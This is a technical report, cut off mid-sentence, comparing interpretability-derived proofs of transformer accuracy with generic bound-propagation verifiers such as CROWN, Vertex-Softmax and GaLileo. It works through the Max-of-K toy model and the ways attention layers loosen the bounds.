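# Interpretability-derived proofs and generic neural network verifiers on transformers

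## The two kinds of proof and the attention head they bound

Neural network verification is the study of how to prove what a trained network does. A proof covers every input in a stated set, whereas a test counts the network's mistakes on a sample of inputs. Researchers have built such proofs for transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models, in two ways that differ in what the researchers know about the network before they begin.

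The older method uses a generic verifier, a program that takes any network and a specification and returns a bound or a verdict, with no account of how the network works. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) sets out the format used in the field's annual competition, where a problem instance consists of a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit. A typical instance has a classifier of handwritten digits, one image, and a limit ε on how far that image may change. The verifier proves the output condition, finds an input that breaks it, or stops without an answer. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150.

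The newer method starts from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse engineer trained weights into an algorithm that a person can follow. Researchers work out how a particular network computes its answers, then build a proof around that explanation. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They call the result a compact proof; this report calls it an interpretability-derived proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a paper on how to judge interpretability claims, describes it as a verifier program that takes two arguments, the weights and an explanation. A generic verifier doesn't take an explanation. The question is how much the explanation tightens the bounds or reduces the computation, compared with what a program can do from the weights alone.

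### One attention head, written out

A transformer reads a sequence of tokens (pieces of text or, in the example below, integers) and represents each one as a vector. An attention head moves information between positions in the sequence. Call the position that receives the information the query and the positions it draws on the keys, and write $z_j$ for the vector at position $j$, as a row. At query position $i$ the head computes

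$$s_j = \frac{z_i\,Q K^{\top} z_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_l e^{s_l}}, \qquad y_i = \sum_j a_j\, z_j V O .$$

Here $Q$, $K$, $V$ and $O$ are the learned query, key, value and output matrices, $d$ is the width of the head, and $s_j$ is the score of key $j$. The middle formula is the softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the weights unchanged, so only differences between scores matter. Raising one key's score by 1 multiplies its weight, relative to the others, by $e \approx 2.72$. The output $y_i$ is the weighted average of the vectors that the value and output matrices produce for each key. In a standard transformer, the residual connection adds this output to the vector already at position $i$.

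Four matrices appear in these formulas, but only in two products. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their account of small transformers on this observation. The product $QK^{\top}$ settles where the head attends, and with the token embeddings on both sides of it they call it the QK circuit. The product $VO$ settles what the head writes once it attends somewhere, and the path from an input token through it to the output is the OV circuit. For a model with a single attention layer and nothing else, they multiply the whole network out and get a sum of end-to-end paths. Let $x_j$ pick out the token at position $j$, let $E$ and $P$ hold the token and position embeddings, let $U$ be the matrix that converts the final vector into outputs, and let $q$ be the last position, where the model gives its answer. Then

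$$\text{output} = \sum_j a_j \,(x_j E + P_j)\,V O U \;+\; (x_q E + P_q)\,U .$$

The last term is the direct path, in which the residual connection carries the query token's vector around the head to the output.

This regrouping is exact for any weights. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026), a work on generic verification, formulates its problem with the same split, using one matrix for the scores and another for the values. The terms "QK circuit" and "OV circuit" come from interpretability, but the split follows from the architecture, so both approaches can use it. Any saving that comes from the regrouping alone is therefore not evidence that understanding a particular model's weights helps.

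### Certificates and their cost

A classifier outputs a number, called a logit, for each possible answer and predicts the answer with the largest logit. The logit margin is the correct answer's logit minus that of a given wrong answer, and the model is right when every margin is positive. Both kinds of proof work by bounding margins from below across many inputs at once.

A certificate is a computed number or verdict that holds for every input in the stated set. Ataei defines a certificate for the maximum of a linear function of a head's output as any number at or above that maximum, provided the procedure that computed it is valid for every instance. The certificate's gap is its distance from the true maximum. Flipping the sign gives certificates for minima, such as the smallest margin. A procedure is sound if it never claims more than is true, but a sound bound can still be useless. For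 example, "the accuracy is at least zero" is true of any model. When a verifier fails to prove that a margin is positive, either some input breaks the prediction or the bound was too loose, and the failure alone doesn't show which. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, call the second case a false alarm.

Each of Gross and colleagues' proofs has two parts. The first is a program $C$ that takes the model's weights and returns a number. The second is a mathematical argument that, for any weights this architecture could have, this number is no higher than the model's true accuracy. A human explanation of the model guides the choice of program, but the argument doesn't assume that the explanation is correct. If the explanation is wrong, or right only for some inputs, the program returns a lower number, which is still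 a valid lower bound on the accuracy.

Many verification algorithms assume real numbers, as Ladner and colleagues note, but actual networks run on finite-precision numbers. A counterexample very close to the boundary can therefore be valid on one machine and not on another. Since 2026 the organisers have put counterexamples that meet the output condition only to within $10^{-4}$ in a separate class. Gross and colleagues likewise prove their theorems over the reals but run the program in 32-bit floating point, and they leave the difference to future work. From here on, "sound" means sound apart from rounding.

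A bound's tightness is how close it comes to the true value. Gross and colleagues measure the tightness of an accuracy bound as $b/\bar{s}$, the proved lower bound divided by the true accuracy, so 1 is perfect. They measure a proof's length by the number of floating-point operations needed to run $C$, since a full record of that run is by far the longest part of the proof. They count the operations by running their code on placeholder arrays that carry only shapes. When the program needs a matrix decomposition, they count only the operations needed to check that it is correct, not those needed to find it.

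The proofs of interest lie between two extremes. A proof that accuracy is at least zero takes no work and has tightness 0. Running the model on every possible input gives tightness 1, but the compute required grows exponentially with the length of the input.

However, the two traditions measure computation in different units, so their figures cannot be compared directly. The competition times generic verifiers in seconds on rented Amazon machines, with a limit for each instance, while the work of checking an interpretability-derived proof is counted in floating-point operations, which do not convert to seconds at a fixed rate. The operation count also omits the human labour of finding the explanation and designing the proof around it, whereas a generic verifier, once written, needs no such labour for the next network.

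### Local robustness and global accuracy

The two traditions have mostly proved different theorems. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) explains part of the reason. Proving that an animal classifier is correct would require a mathematical definition of which pictures show a dog, and anyone who could write that definition would hardly need the network. A robustness proof avoids this problem because it compares the network only with itself, showing that a small change to the input does not change the answer.

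Liu and colleagues state the robustness theorem for transformers that classify the sentiment of a text. The model receives a sentence as a list of word vectors, and the vectors of some chosen words can each move anywhere within distance ε of where they started. The theorem is that, for every such change, the logit of the label the model gave to the original sentence stays above all the others. They check whether the proof succeeds for a given ε and also search for the largest ε at which it does.

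The label in this theorem is the one the model predicts, which may be wrong. A sentence that the model misclassifies can therefore receive an excellent robustness certificate, as long as the model gives the same wrong label throughout the region. The region is continuous, and nearly all of its points are vectors that don't correspond to any word. Liu and colleagues defend this choice on practical grounds, arguing that the region covers any synonym whose vector falls inside it, so an attacker can't change the label by swapping in such a word.

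Interpretability-derived proofs have aimed at a global accuracy bound. For a model $\mathcal{M}$, a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs $t$ with correct labels $l$, and a function $f$ that is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, Gross and colleagues prove statements of the form

$$\bar{s} = \mathbb{E}_{(l,t)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[f(l,\mathcal{M}(t))\big] \;\ge\; b .$$

If $b$ is 0.9 and all inputs are equally likely, the model answers at least 90 per cent of possible inputs correctly. This bound requires a task where a formula gives the right answer, and Bollig's example of dogs and cats has no such formula. The proofs therefore rely on toy arithmetic tasks partly because the theorem needs a formula, and only partly because larger models are hard to interpret.

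A certified radius from a generic verifier can't be meaningfully compared with a certified accuracy from an interpretability-derived proof. A radius of 0.05 around one sentence gives no guarantee about the next sentence, and an accuracy bound of 0.95 over sequences of integers gives none about vectors between the integers' embeddings. If a generic verifier succeeds on 95 per cent of its test cases, it has shown that the model's answer stays constant around those inputs, whether or not the answer is right, so the result is not a proof of 95 per cent accuracy. Neither kind of theorem is simply harder to prove. A single bad point invalidates a local certificate, while an accuracy bound drops only a little for each input the proof gives up on. But the local theorem covers only the neighbourhood of one input, and the global theorem has to account for all inputs.

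A usable comparison requires proving the same statement both ways, and neither approach rules this out. The competition's specification language already allows a union of many boxes as the input condition. The accuracy programs of Gross and colleagues certify each group of inputs in one step and add up the groups in another, so a different method could in principle do the certifying.

### The model that picks the largest number

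The following sections use the main test case of Gross and colleagues, who trained a tiny transformer to output the largest of $K$ integers. In this task, which they call Max-of-K, $K = 4$ and the integers range from 0 to 63. The model has one layer with one attention head, vectors of width 32, and no multilayer perceptron, normalisation or bias terms. The sizes of its matrices imply 8,320 weights. There are $64^4 = 16{,}777{,}216$ possible inputs, and they chose four as the longest sequence length for which running the model on every input was feasible.

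Models were trained from 151 random seeds, each on 384,000 random sequences, which is less than 2.5 per cent of the possible inputs. Each run took under one hour on a single processor. The models' mean accuracy over all possible inputs is 0.9992, with a standard deviation of 0.0015 across seeds. Because accuracy was measured on every possible input, the true value that each bound should approach is known exactly, which is rare in verification.

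Gross and colleagues deliberately chose such a small model to find out whether it is possible to reason about a transformer using less computation than trying every input. The small size also makes this a favorable case for interpretability, and they leave open whether anyone can extract an equally faithful explanation from a large model.

To see what the model learned, they split each circuit once more, into a part that depends on which token is at a position and a part that depends on the position itself. They move the average position embedding into the token part, so the position part holds only deviations from that average. The split is again exact, and it leaves five tables of numbers that together determine everything the model does.

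| Table | Size | What an entry holds |
|---|---|---|
| EQKE | 64 × 64 | score that a query token gives to a key token (before division by √d) |
| EQKP | 64 × 4 | correction to that score for the key's position |
| EVOU | 64 × 64 | what full attention to a token adds to each output logit |
| PVOU | 4 × 64 | correction to that output for the position |
| EU | 64 × 64 | what the query token adds to each logit by the direct path |

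The scores are almost one-dimensional. A singular-value decomposition breaks a matrix into a sum of simple patterns, each the product of one column of numbers and one row, ordered by size. For EQKE, the first pattern has size 7,800 on average and the second has size 13. The query side of the first pattern is nearly flat, with a value of about 0.1243 for every query token, compared with 1/8 if it were perfectly flat. The key side increases steadily with the size of the token, so a key's score depends on its size and hardly at all on the query. After division by $\sqrt{d}$, the score rises by 1.236 on average for each step in token size, with a standard deviation of 0.056 across the models. Since $e^{1.236} \approx 3.44$, each integer gets about 3.4 times the attention of the integer just below it.

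Position matters very little. The entries of EQKP average 0.31 after the same division, which is a quarter of the change produced by one step in token size. When Gross and colleagues set the whole table to zero, mean accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993.

On the output side, the head copies the token it attends to, raising that token's logit far above the rest. In EVOU, the diagonal entry exceeds the average off-diagonal entry by 21.68 ± 0.83 across models. The pattern fails for the smallest integers. In the most closely studied model, the diagonal entry is the largest in its row only for tokens above 5, and the threshold averages 6.6 across all the models. This barely reduces accuracy, because copying a small token matters only when that token is the maximum. Just $7^4 = 2{,}401$ sequences, about one in 7,000, consist entirely of integers from 0 to 6. The 384,000 examples in a training run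 would have included about 55 of them, which is probably why the models never learned to copy these tokens properly.

The remaining output tables are small. PVOU is negligible, and entries of the direct path have a typical magnitude of 2.54. In the plotted model, the direct path mostly adds a mild bias towards larger numbers, whatever the query is. This bias makes sense because the largest of four random integers is usually large.

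A rough calculation with these averages shows how the parts work together and which inputs make a proof difficult. Suppose the input holds one 50 and three much smaller numbers. Nearly all the attention goes to the 50, and its logit exceeds the others by roughly 21.7. If the small numbers are replaced with three copies of 48, the 50 still gets about 80 per cent of the attention, and its logit exceeds that of 48 by about 12.9. With three copies of 49, its share falls to 53 per cent and its margin over 49 to about 1.5, which is less than a typical entry of the direct path. The trained models still get such inputs right nearly always, and the bias towards larger numbers, if anything, helps them. In an experiment, one can set the leftover tables to zero and check that the average accuracy holds up, but a proof has to allow for each leftover term taking its most harmful value unless it includes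 a reason why the term can't.

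## How bound-propagation verifiers treat an attention layer

For a transformer, a generic verifier usually receives a box around one real input, in which every coordinate of a token's vector may change by up to ε. It then goes through the network one operation at a time, computing bounds on each result from the bounds on that operation's inputs, a method called bound propagation. The method doesn't enumerate the points in the box, so it can handle infinitely many of them.

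### Intervals

The simplest version, interval bound propagation, stores a lower and an upper limit for every number in the computation. Queries, keys and values are linear in the token vectors, so their limits are easy to find. If each $z_i$ stays within ε of its starting value, a weighted sum $\sum_i w_i z_i$ stays within $\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$ of its starting value. A score is the sum of the products of matching query and key coordinates. Each product is smallest and largest at endpoints of the two coordinates' ranges, so the verifier multiplies the four pairs of endpoints and keeps the smallest and largest results. Summing the smallest results over the coordinates gives the score's lower limit, and summing the largest gives its upper limit. Together, these limits form a score box, which bounds each score separately and doesn't record how the scores move together.

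In the softmax, a key's weight is lowest when its own score is at the lower limit and every other score is at the upper limit, and highest in the reverse case. Suppose a head attends to two keys whose values are simply the numbers 2 and 1, and both scores can lie anywhere in [0, 1]. The first key's weight is

$$a_1 = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_1-s_2)}},$$

which ranges from 0.269 to 0.731. The second key's weight has the same range. Treating the two weights as independent, the verifier gets a lowest output of 2 × 0.269 + 1 × 0.269 = 0.81 and a highest output of 2.19. But the weights always add up to one, so the output is really $1 + a_1$, which lies between 1.27 and 1.73. The interval answer is three times as wide as the truth, and it includes numbers that no average of 1 and 2 could equal.

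The error also depends on how far the values are from zero. If both values rise by 100, to 102 and 101, the true output also rises by 100 and its range is still 0.46 wide, but the interval range widens to about 94.

### Linear bounds, substituted backwards

Linear relaxation reduces this loss by recording how each number depends on the input. For each nonlinear operation, the verifier finds a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound that hold over the range its input can take. For the exponential on [0, 1], the chord $1 + 1.718s$ lies above the curve, and the parallel tangent $0.788 + 1.718s$, which is 0.21 lower than the chord, lies below it.

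CROWN, the standard algorithm of this kind, starts at the output and works backwards. Suppose the logit margin is $2p - 3r$, where $p$ and $r$ are results of nonlinear operations. To bound the margin from below, the verifier replaces $p$ with its lower line. It replaces $r$ with its upper line, because $r$ has a negative coefficient. This leaves a linear function of the numbers one layer earlier, and the verifier repeats the step until only the input $x$ remains:

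$$\text{margin}(x) \;\ge\; \Lambda\cdot x + \Delta \;\ge\; \Lambda\cdot x_0 + \Delta - \varepsilon\sum_i |\Lambda_i| .$$

Here $x_0$ is the centre of the box, and $\Lambda$ and $\Delta$ are the coefficients that result from the substitutions. If an input coordinate affects the output through two paths with opposite effects, its coefficients can cancel before the last step takes the worst case. Interval propagation takes a worst case at every operation, so the opposite effects cannot cancel. Programs such as auto_LiRPA, the library behind *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020), carry out these substitutions automatically.

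The first verifier for transformers, presented in *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), used this framework. The chord and tangent for an operation depend on the limits of its input, so the verifier needs limits on every intermediate number before it can bound the output. In an attention layer, each position's output depends on every position's input, so the number of coefficient matrices in a fully backward method grows with the square of the sentence length. To reduce this computation, the verifier pushed linear bounds forwards through the attention layers, as functions of the perturbed words only, and used backward substitution everywhere else. On reduced models trained on Yelp reviews, this mixed method certified an average radius of 0.946 in 26 seconds, compared with 0.947 in 140 seconds for the fully backward method. A fully forward method took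 12 seconds, but its looser bounds certified a radius of only 0.599.

They also compared the linear bounds with intervals. For each of ten correctly classified test sentences, they searched for the largest Euclidean distance one word's vector could move while the model's answer was certified not to change. For a one-layer Yelp classifier, the average was 0.483 with linear bounds and 0.00031 with intervals. They then searched the vocabulary for the nearest word that changes the answer, and found it at an average distance of 1.005. The true radius can't be larger than that, and it may be smaller, since a vector that belongs to no word might change the answer at a shorter distance. The average radius certified with linear bounds is therefore at least 48 per cent of the average true radius for the one-layer model. With three layers, the linear bounds certified 0.072 against an upper limit of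 1.090, and the interval radius fell below one billionth.

These models were also easier to verify than ordinary transformers. Shi and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation from layer normalisation, which tightened the bounds with little loss of accuracy. They left out pretrained models such as BERT because no method could bound them tightly.

### The query-key product

Attention adds two operations that an ordinary feed-forward network lacks. One is the product of a query coordinate $x$ and a key coordinate $y$ when the perturbation moves both. (When the query can't move, the score is linear in the key and needs no relaxation.) If $x$ lies in $[l_x, u_x]$ and $y$ in $[l_y, u_y]$, then $x - l_x$ and $y - l_y$ are never negative, so neither is their product. Multiplying it out gives a plane that lies below $xy$:

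$$xy \;\ge\; l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y .$$

The other three pairs of non-negative differences give one more lower plane and two upper planes:

$$xy \ge u_y x + u_x y - u_x u_y, \qquad xy \le u_y x + l_x y - l_x u_y, \qquad xy \le l_y x + u_x y - u_x l_y .$$

These are the McCormick planes. Shi and colleagues used the first lower plane and the first upper plane, and proved that no other plane has a smaller average gap over the rectangle. The average gap is the product of the half-widths of the ranges of $x$ and $y$. The first lower plane is exact along the edges $x = l_x$ and $y = l_y$, but at the opposite corner its gap is four times the average. For example, if both numbers lie in [−1, 1], the plane gives −3 at $x = y = 1$, where the product is 1. A score sums one such product for each dimension of the head, so in the Max-of-K model it sums 32 products, each with its own gap.

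A small average gap matters less than a small gap at the input where the margin is lowest, as Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, point out. Nobody knows that input in advance, so they built families of valid planes and let an optimiser choose among them. One family blends the two McCormick planes on each side, since any weighted average of two lower bounds is also a lower bound. The other starts from a curved bound. Writing $m_x, m_y$ for the midpoints of the ranges and $\epsilon_x, \epsilon_y$ for their half-widths, the function

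$$L(x,y) = xy + \frac{\epsilon_y}{2\epsilon_x}(x-m_x)^2 + \frac{\epsilon_x}{2\epsilon_y}(y-m_y)^2 - \epsilon_x\epsilon_y$$

is convex and never exceeds $xy$ on the rectangle, so every plane tangent to it is a valid lower bound. The optimiser moves the point of contact.

The gains were consistent but small. On the Yelp and movie-review tasks that Shi and colleagues had used, the blended planes raised the average Euclidean radius from 0.3065 to 0.3232 with one layer and from 0.1300 to 0.1415 with three. On the one-layer movie-review model, the radius rose only from 0.4657 to 0.4680, and the tangent planes did worse than the old fixed ones. Checking one radius on a three-layer model took up to 100 seconds, compared with up to 21 for the fixed planes. In their introduction, Huang and colleagues write that the method verifies 85 per cent of the instances that existing methods cannot. Their results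 support only the weaker claim that it finds a larger radius in more than 85 per cent of cases. Liu and colleagues tighten the bounds on the product differently, using a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to combine the planes.

α-CROWN applies the same kind of optimisation across the whole network. It treats the slopes of the linear bounds as variables and adjusts them to raise the final lower bound on the margin. Every allowed setting gives a sound bound, so the optimiser can stop at any time, and a poor choice of slope costs only tightness.

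### The softmax

The other hard operation is the softmax. Shi and colleagues split it into exponentials, a sum, a reciprocal and a product, and relaxed each nonlinear piece with its own lines. In the two-key example, write $\delta = s_1 - s_2$, which lies between −1 and 1. Bounding first the exponential and then the reciprocal, with the standard formulas for each, gives

$$0.353 + 0.316\,\delta \;\le\; a_1 \;\le\; 0.731 + 0.269\,\delta .$$

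Over the whole range of δ, these lines only prove that $a_1$ lies between 0.04 and 1.00, which is looser than the interval limits of 0.269 and 0.731. A program can keep both sets of limits, since both are sound, but the example shows how errors build up when one approximation rests on another. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports the same effect in simulations. For low-weight keys, the linear upper bound was looser than the constant one by at least a factor of ten.

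Their remedy was to linearize only at the end. They first derived curved bounds on the whole softmax, with a convex lower bound and a concave upper bound. The best of these usually came from bounding the logarithm of a weight and then exponentiating. CROWN needs linear bounds, so the verifier then replaces each curve with a single tangent. In the two-key example, the tangents at the midpoint place $a_1$ between 0.22 and 0.79.

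This change alone made a large difference on attention networks that classify MNIST handwritten digits. Wei and colleagues tried to certify 500 test images on each of three networks. On the medium-sized network, at a pixel radius of 5/256, the share certified rose from 30.0 to 71.6 per cent. On a transformer for movie reviews, the best of the new bounds raised the share only from 45.0 to 47.2 per cent at radius 0.1 and made no difference at 0.02 or 0.04. A better softmax bound helps only to the extent that the old one was preventing certification.

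*GaLileo* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) bounds each softmax weight with one plane below and one above, each a function of all the scores. A key's weight always rises with its own score and falls with every other score, so its lowest value occurs at a known corner of the score box. The lower plane equals the true weight at that corner. Its slope for each score is the smaller of the derivative at the corner and the average slope along the box edge that leads away from the corner in that score's direction. Each slope depends only on its own edge, which avoids checking a number of cases that grows exponentially with sentence length. The upper plane is built the same way from the opposite corner. Each plane meets the interval's limit at its corner and lies inside it elsewhere, so the planes never give a worse range for a single weight than the interval does. Zhang and colleagues report certified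 radii up to 3.24 times those of Shi and colleagues' method, with similar running times.

The planes also tighten the output bound, where the interval method lost the most precision. In the example, GaLileo's lower planes are $a_1 \ge 0.466 + 0.197\delta$ and $a_2 \ge 0.466 - 0.197\delta$. Adding the second to twice the first cancels half of the δ term and gives an output of at least $1.397 + 0.197\delta$. The minimum of this bound is 1.20, compared with 0.81 from intervals.

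### Solving the softmax exactly over a score box

All these methods bound the weights first and only afterwards combine them with the values. In Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, the two steps become one problem. Let $c_j$ be the contribution that key $j$ would make to the margin if it had all the attention. Given limits $\ell_j \le s_j \le u_j$ on the scores, the problem is to find

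$$\min_{\ell \le s \le u}\; \frac{\sum_j c_j e^{s_j}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}} .$$

They prove that the minimum over $K$ keys is always one of $K + 1$ easily listed candidates.

The proof starts by fixing every score except $s_i$ and writing $y = e^{s_i}$. The objective becomes $(c_i y + A)/(y + D)$, where $A$ and $D$ are constants, and its derivative is $(c_i D - A)/(y + D)^2$. The sign of the derivative doesn't depend on $y$, so the objective only rises, only falls or stays constant as the score increases. The score can therefore be moved to one end of its range without increasing the objective. Doing this for each score in turn leads to a vertex of the box, where every score is at one of its limits.

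A box has $2^K$ vertices, which is 65,536 for 16 keys, so a second step narrows the search. Let ρ be the minimum value of the objective. The objective is at least ρ everywhere, so $\sum_j (c_j - \rho)e^{s_j}$ is never negative, and it is zero at the minimum. A scoring pattern that achieves the minimum must therefore also minimise this sum, and each key's term can be minimised separately. Keys with $c_j$ below ρ take their highest score and keys with $c_j$ above ρ take their lowest. The verifier doesn't know ρ beforehand, but once it has sorted the keys by $c_j$, the switch from highest to lowest can happen in only $K + 1$ places, and running totals give the objective at each of them. The running time grows as $K \log K$ because of the sorting.

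With values 2 and 1, there are three candidates for the minimum. Setting both scores to 0 or both to 1 gives an output of 1.5. Setting the score to 1 for the key with value 1 and to 0 for the other key gives 1.27, the true minimum. The same calculation gives a maximum of 1.73. The formulas of the earlier methods give the following ranges for the same example.

| Treatment of the softmax | Proved range of the output |
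|---|---|
| A separate interval for each weight | 0.81 to 2.19 |
| Lines for the exponential, then for the reciprocal | 0.74 to 2.46 |
| One tangent to each logarithmic bound of Wei and colleagues | 1.11 to 1.90 |
| The corner planes of Zhang and colleagues | 1.20 to 1.80 |
| The exact solution of Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi | 1.27 to 1.73 |

Vertex-Softmax returns the tightest lower bound that any sound method can compute from only the contributions $c_j$ and the score limits. A sound bound must hold at every point in the score box, including the point where the minimum occurs, so it can't exceed that minimum, which Vertex-Softmax already returns. A tighter certificate has to use information that the box leaves out, such as a relation between the scores.

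Suppose every allowed change to the input moves the two scores by the same amount, so that they are always equal. The output is then always 1.5. But the score box is unchanged, so the exact solution over it is still 1.27, at a pair of scores that no input produces. Such relations between scores could come from an explanation of the weights, although a program might also find them from the weights alone.

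### Gains in certified inputs

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi turn this into a verifier, Vertex-CROWN, which uses CROWN to compute the score limits and lower bounds on the contributions $c_j$, then solves the softmax step exactly. Their main tests use small networks that cut an MNIST image into patches, treat each patch as a token, and pass the attention output to a linear classifier. The networks told zeros from ones with about 99 per cent accuracy. With 16 tokens, they trained three networks from different seeds and tried to certify up to 1,000 correctly classified images for each. At a radius of 0.03 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, plain CROWN certified 20.3 per cent of the images and Vertex-CROWN 77.8 per cent. With 49 tokens and two seeds, the figures were 46.5 and 92.5 per cent.

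The improvement is largest where the regions are so wide that the old relaxation fails. In the 16-token test, CROWN certified 73.8 per cent of images at radius 0.02, with an average lower bound on the margin of 1.9. At radius 0.05 it certified 0.2 per cent, with an average bound of −74.5. Vertex-CROWN still certified 26.0 per cent at the larger radius, and its average bound fell only from 4.6 to −2.1.

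Distinguishing all ten digits is much harder, because the verifier must prove nine margins positive for each image. At radius 0.02, CROWN certified 3.3 per cent of images and Vertex-CROWN certified 12.9 per cent. At radius 0.03, the shares fell to 0.1 and 1.2 per cent. These rates again exclude the images that the model misclassifies, about one in eight.

The next tests added a residual connection and a multilayer perceptron after the attention to make a full transformer block. In these tests, the verifier also computes plain CROWN's bound for each wrong answer and keeps the better of the two. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, this hybrid raised the certified share at radius 0.02 from 5.6 to 14.0 per cent, over five seeds with 100 images per seed. Misclassified images count as failures, and the model classified only 70.8 per cent of images correctly. For a smaller block,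 the share rose from 9.6 to 25.2 per cent.

The full-block results required more computation. On a comparable MNIST block, plain CROWN took 0.11 seconds per image and the hybrid took 1.13 seconds. Solving the softmax took about 0.02 per cent of the hybrid's time, and nearly all the rest went on bounding the scores, the values and the layers after the attention.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also compared the method with α-CROWN and with branch-and-bound, which splits the input region into pieces and bounds each piece separately. They gave branch-and-bound 600 seconds per instance and counted unfinished runs as failures. The table gives the share of instances certified and the average time.

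| Attention block and radius | CROWN | α-CROWN | Vertex-CROWN | Branch-and-bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 keys, width 16, radius 0.05 | 12.5% (0.16 s) | 50.0% (1.5 s) | 62.5% (0.03 s) | 50.0% (268 s) |
| 4 keys, width 32, radius 0.03 | 8.3% (0.19 s) | 25.0% (1.8 s) | 50.0% (0.04 s) | 29.2% (395 s) |
| Multi-head with residual, radius 0.03 | 31.3% (0.18 s) | 41.0% (3.7 s) | 33.7% (0.07 s) | not run |
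| Multi-head with residual, radius 0.05 | 0.0% (0.17 s) | 6.7% (3.7 s) | 16.3% (0.07 s) | not run |

The first two rows are synthetic blocks with 24 trials each, so Vertex-CROWN's lead of 62.5 to 50.0 per cent is only three trials. Its speed advantage is much more certain. On those blocks it was over 40 times as fast as α-CROWN and thousands of times as fast as branch-and-bound. Solving the softmax step exactly doesn't guarantee a better certificate for the whole block, however. In the third row, α-CROWN certified more because it could adjust its slopes throughout the network, while Vertex-CROWN had to rely on looser bounds on the values.

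The exact method also fails to certify long inputs. In a synthetic test at radius 0.02, with score boxes from interval products, it certified 18.0 per cent of 600 trials with four keys, while the logarithmic bounds of Wei and colleagues certified 12.8 per cent. The exact method certified 0.7 per cent with 16 keys, and neither method certified anything with 32 or more. At 128 keys, the exact method's lower bound on the margin was on average 0.54 below the lowest margin an attack found.

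Tightening bounds outside the attention layer can also help. *DROWN* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) tightened only the bounds on the inputs to ReLU units and certified radii up to 4.68 times larger for transformers, with about twice the running time.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi traced the remaining gap between the verifier's bound and the true minimum, using tiny examples where a fine grid of inputs gives a good estimate of that minimum. In a single row of attention, the gap averaged 0.205, of which 0.157 came from bounding the values separately from the scores. The verifier paired each key's worst contribution with the worst attention pattern, even when no single input produced both. Ataei avoids this by relaxing scores and values together. On every head of GPT-2 small, his certificate was tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN, typically by a factor of four to twenty.

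## Why bounding one operation at a time is loose on attention

The score and the value depend on the same token, so a change to the token changes both. Bounding them with separate intervals ignores this dependence, which makes the bound less accurate.

In the Max-of-K model, suppose the largest number is 50 and the verifier treats the other three as a group, each anywhere from 40 to 49. Only a 40 raises the logit for the wrong answer 40, and a 40 gets almost no attention next to a 50. The 49s draw attention away from the 50, but they raise the logit for 49. With the average weights given earlier, and ignoring positions and the direct path, the smallest margin of 50 over 40 on these inputs is about 11.6. A verifier that keeps separate intervals for attention and output has to allow for three tokens that attract as much attention as 49s and also raise the logit for 40, so its lower bound on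 the same margin is about 1.5.

Ataei works out how large this loss is for a single head, and how much of it a program can recover from the weights alone. His work is a recent single-author preprint, so others have had little time to check the theorems or repeat the experiments.

### A key whose score rises as its value falls

His smallest example has two keys and a query that can't move. The head's output is read along one direction, so each key's value is a single number, and the aim is an upper bound on the output. The second key is fixed, with score 0 and value −1. The first key moves along a line. At position $t$, anywhere between $-\rho$ and $\rho$, its score is $\lambda t$ and its value is $-2t$, so whatever raises the score lowers the value. The output is

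$$\varphi(t) = -1 + \frac{1-2t}{1+e^{-\lambda t}} .$$

Take $\lambda = \rho = \tfrac12$. The output reaches its maximum, −0.12, at $t = -\tfrac12$, where the first key has its highest value, 1, and its lowest attention, 0.438. The intervals bound the value by 1 and the attention by 0.562 separately, and combining them gives an upper bound of +0.12. The head's output is therefore always negative, but a verifier that works from these intervals can't prove it. For $\lambda$ and $\rho$ up to ½, the bound is too high by $(1+2\rho)\tanh(\lambda\rho/2)$.

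A cleverer calculation with the same intervals wouldn't help. Ataei compares this head with another in which the first key moves in a square, with its score depending on one coordinate and its value on the other. The intervals are the same, but the score and the value can now reach their maximums together, and the output does reach +0.12. A method that receives only the intervals must return the same bound for both heads. That bound has to be at least 0.12 to be sound on the square, so it is at least 0.12 on the line as well.

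Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi acknowledge that this also applies to Vertex-Softmax. Zhang and colleagues had designed GaLileo to address a different loss, that of the dependencies among the scores.

### First-order and second-order accuracy

Making the perturbation smaller doesn't remove the looseness. With $\lambda = \tfrac12$ and a small radius $\rho$, the output of the two-key head moves over a range of about $1.75\rho$, and the interval bound overshoots by about $0.25\rho$, which remains a seventh of that range however small $\rho$ gets.

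Ataei calls a certificate first-order if its gap shrinks at least in proportion to the radius, and second-order if it shrinks at least in proportion to the square of the radius. Halving the radius cuts a second-order gap to a quarter but only halves the output's movement, so the gap becomes negligible relative to the movement as the radius shrinks. To make the gap 100 times smaller, a first-order certificate needs a radius 100 times smaller, while a second-order certificate needs one only ten times smaller.

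His first-order method is the pattern polytope certificate. It starts from an interval for each score and derives from these a lowest and a highest attention weight for each key, $a_j^{\text{lo}}$ and $a_j^{\text{hi}}$. Let Δ be the width of the widest score interval, and let $\hat a$ be the list of weights when every score is at its midpoint. Ataei proves that the absolute differences between $\hat a$ and any list of weights the head can produce add up to at most Δ/2. The pattern polytope $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of all lists of weights that add up to one and respect these limits. If $h_j^{\max}$ is the highest value that key $j$ can reach, the certificate is

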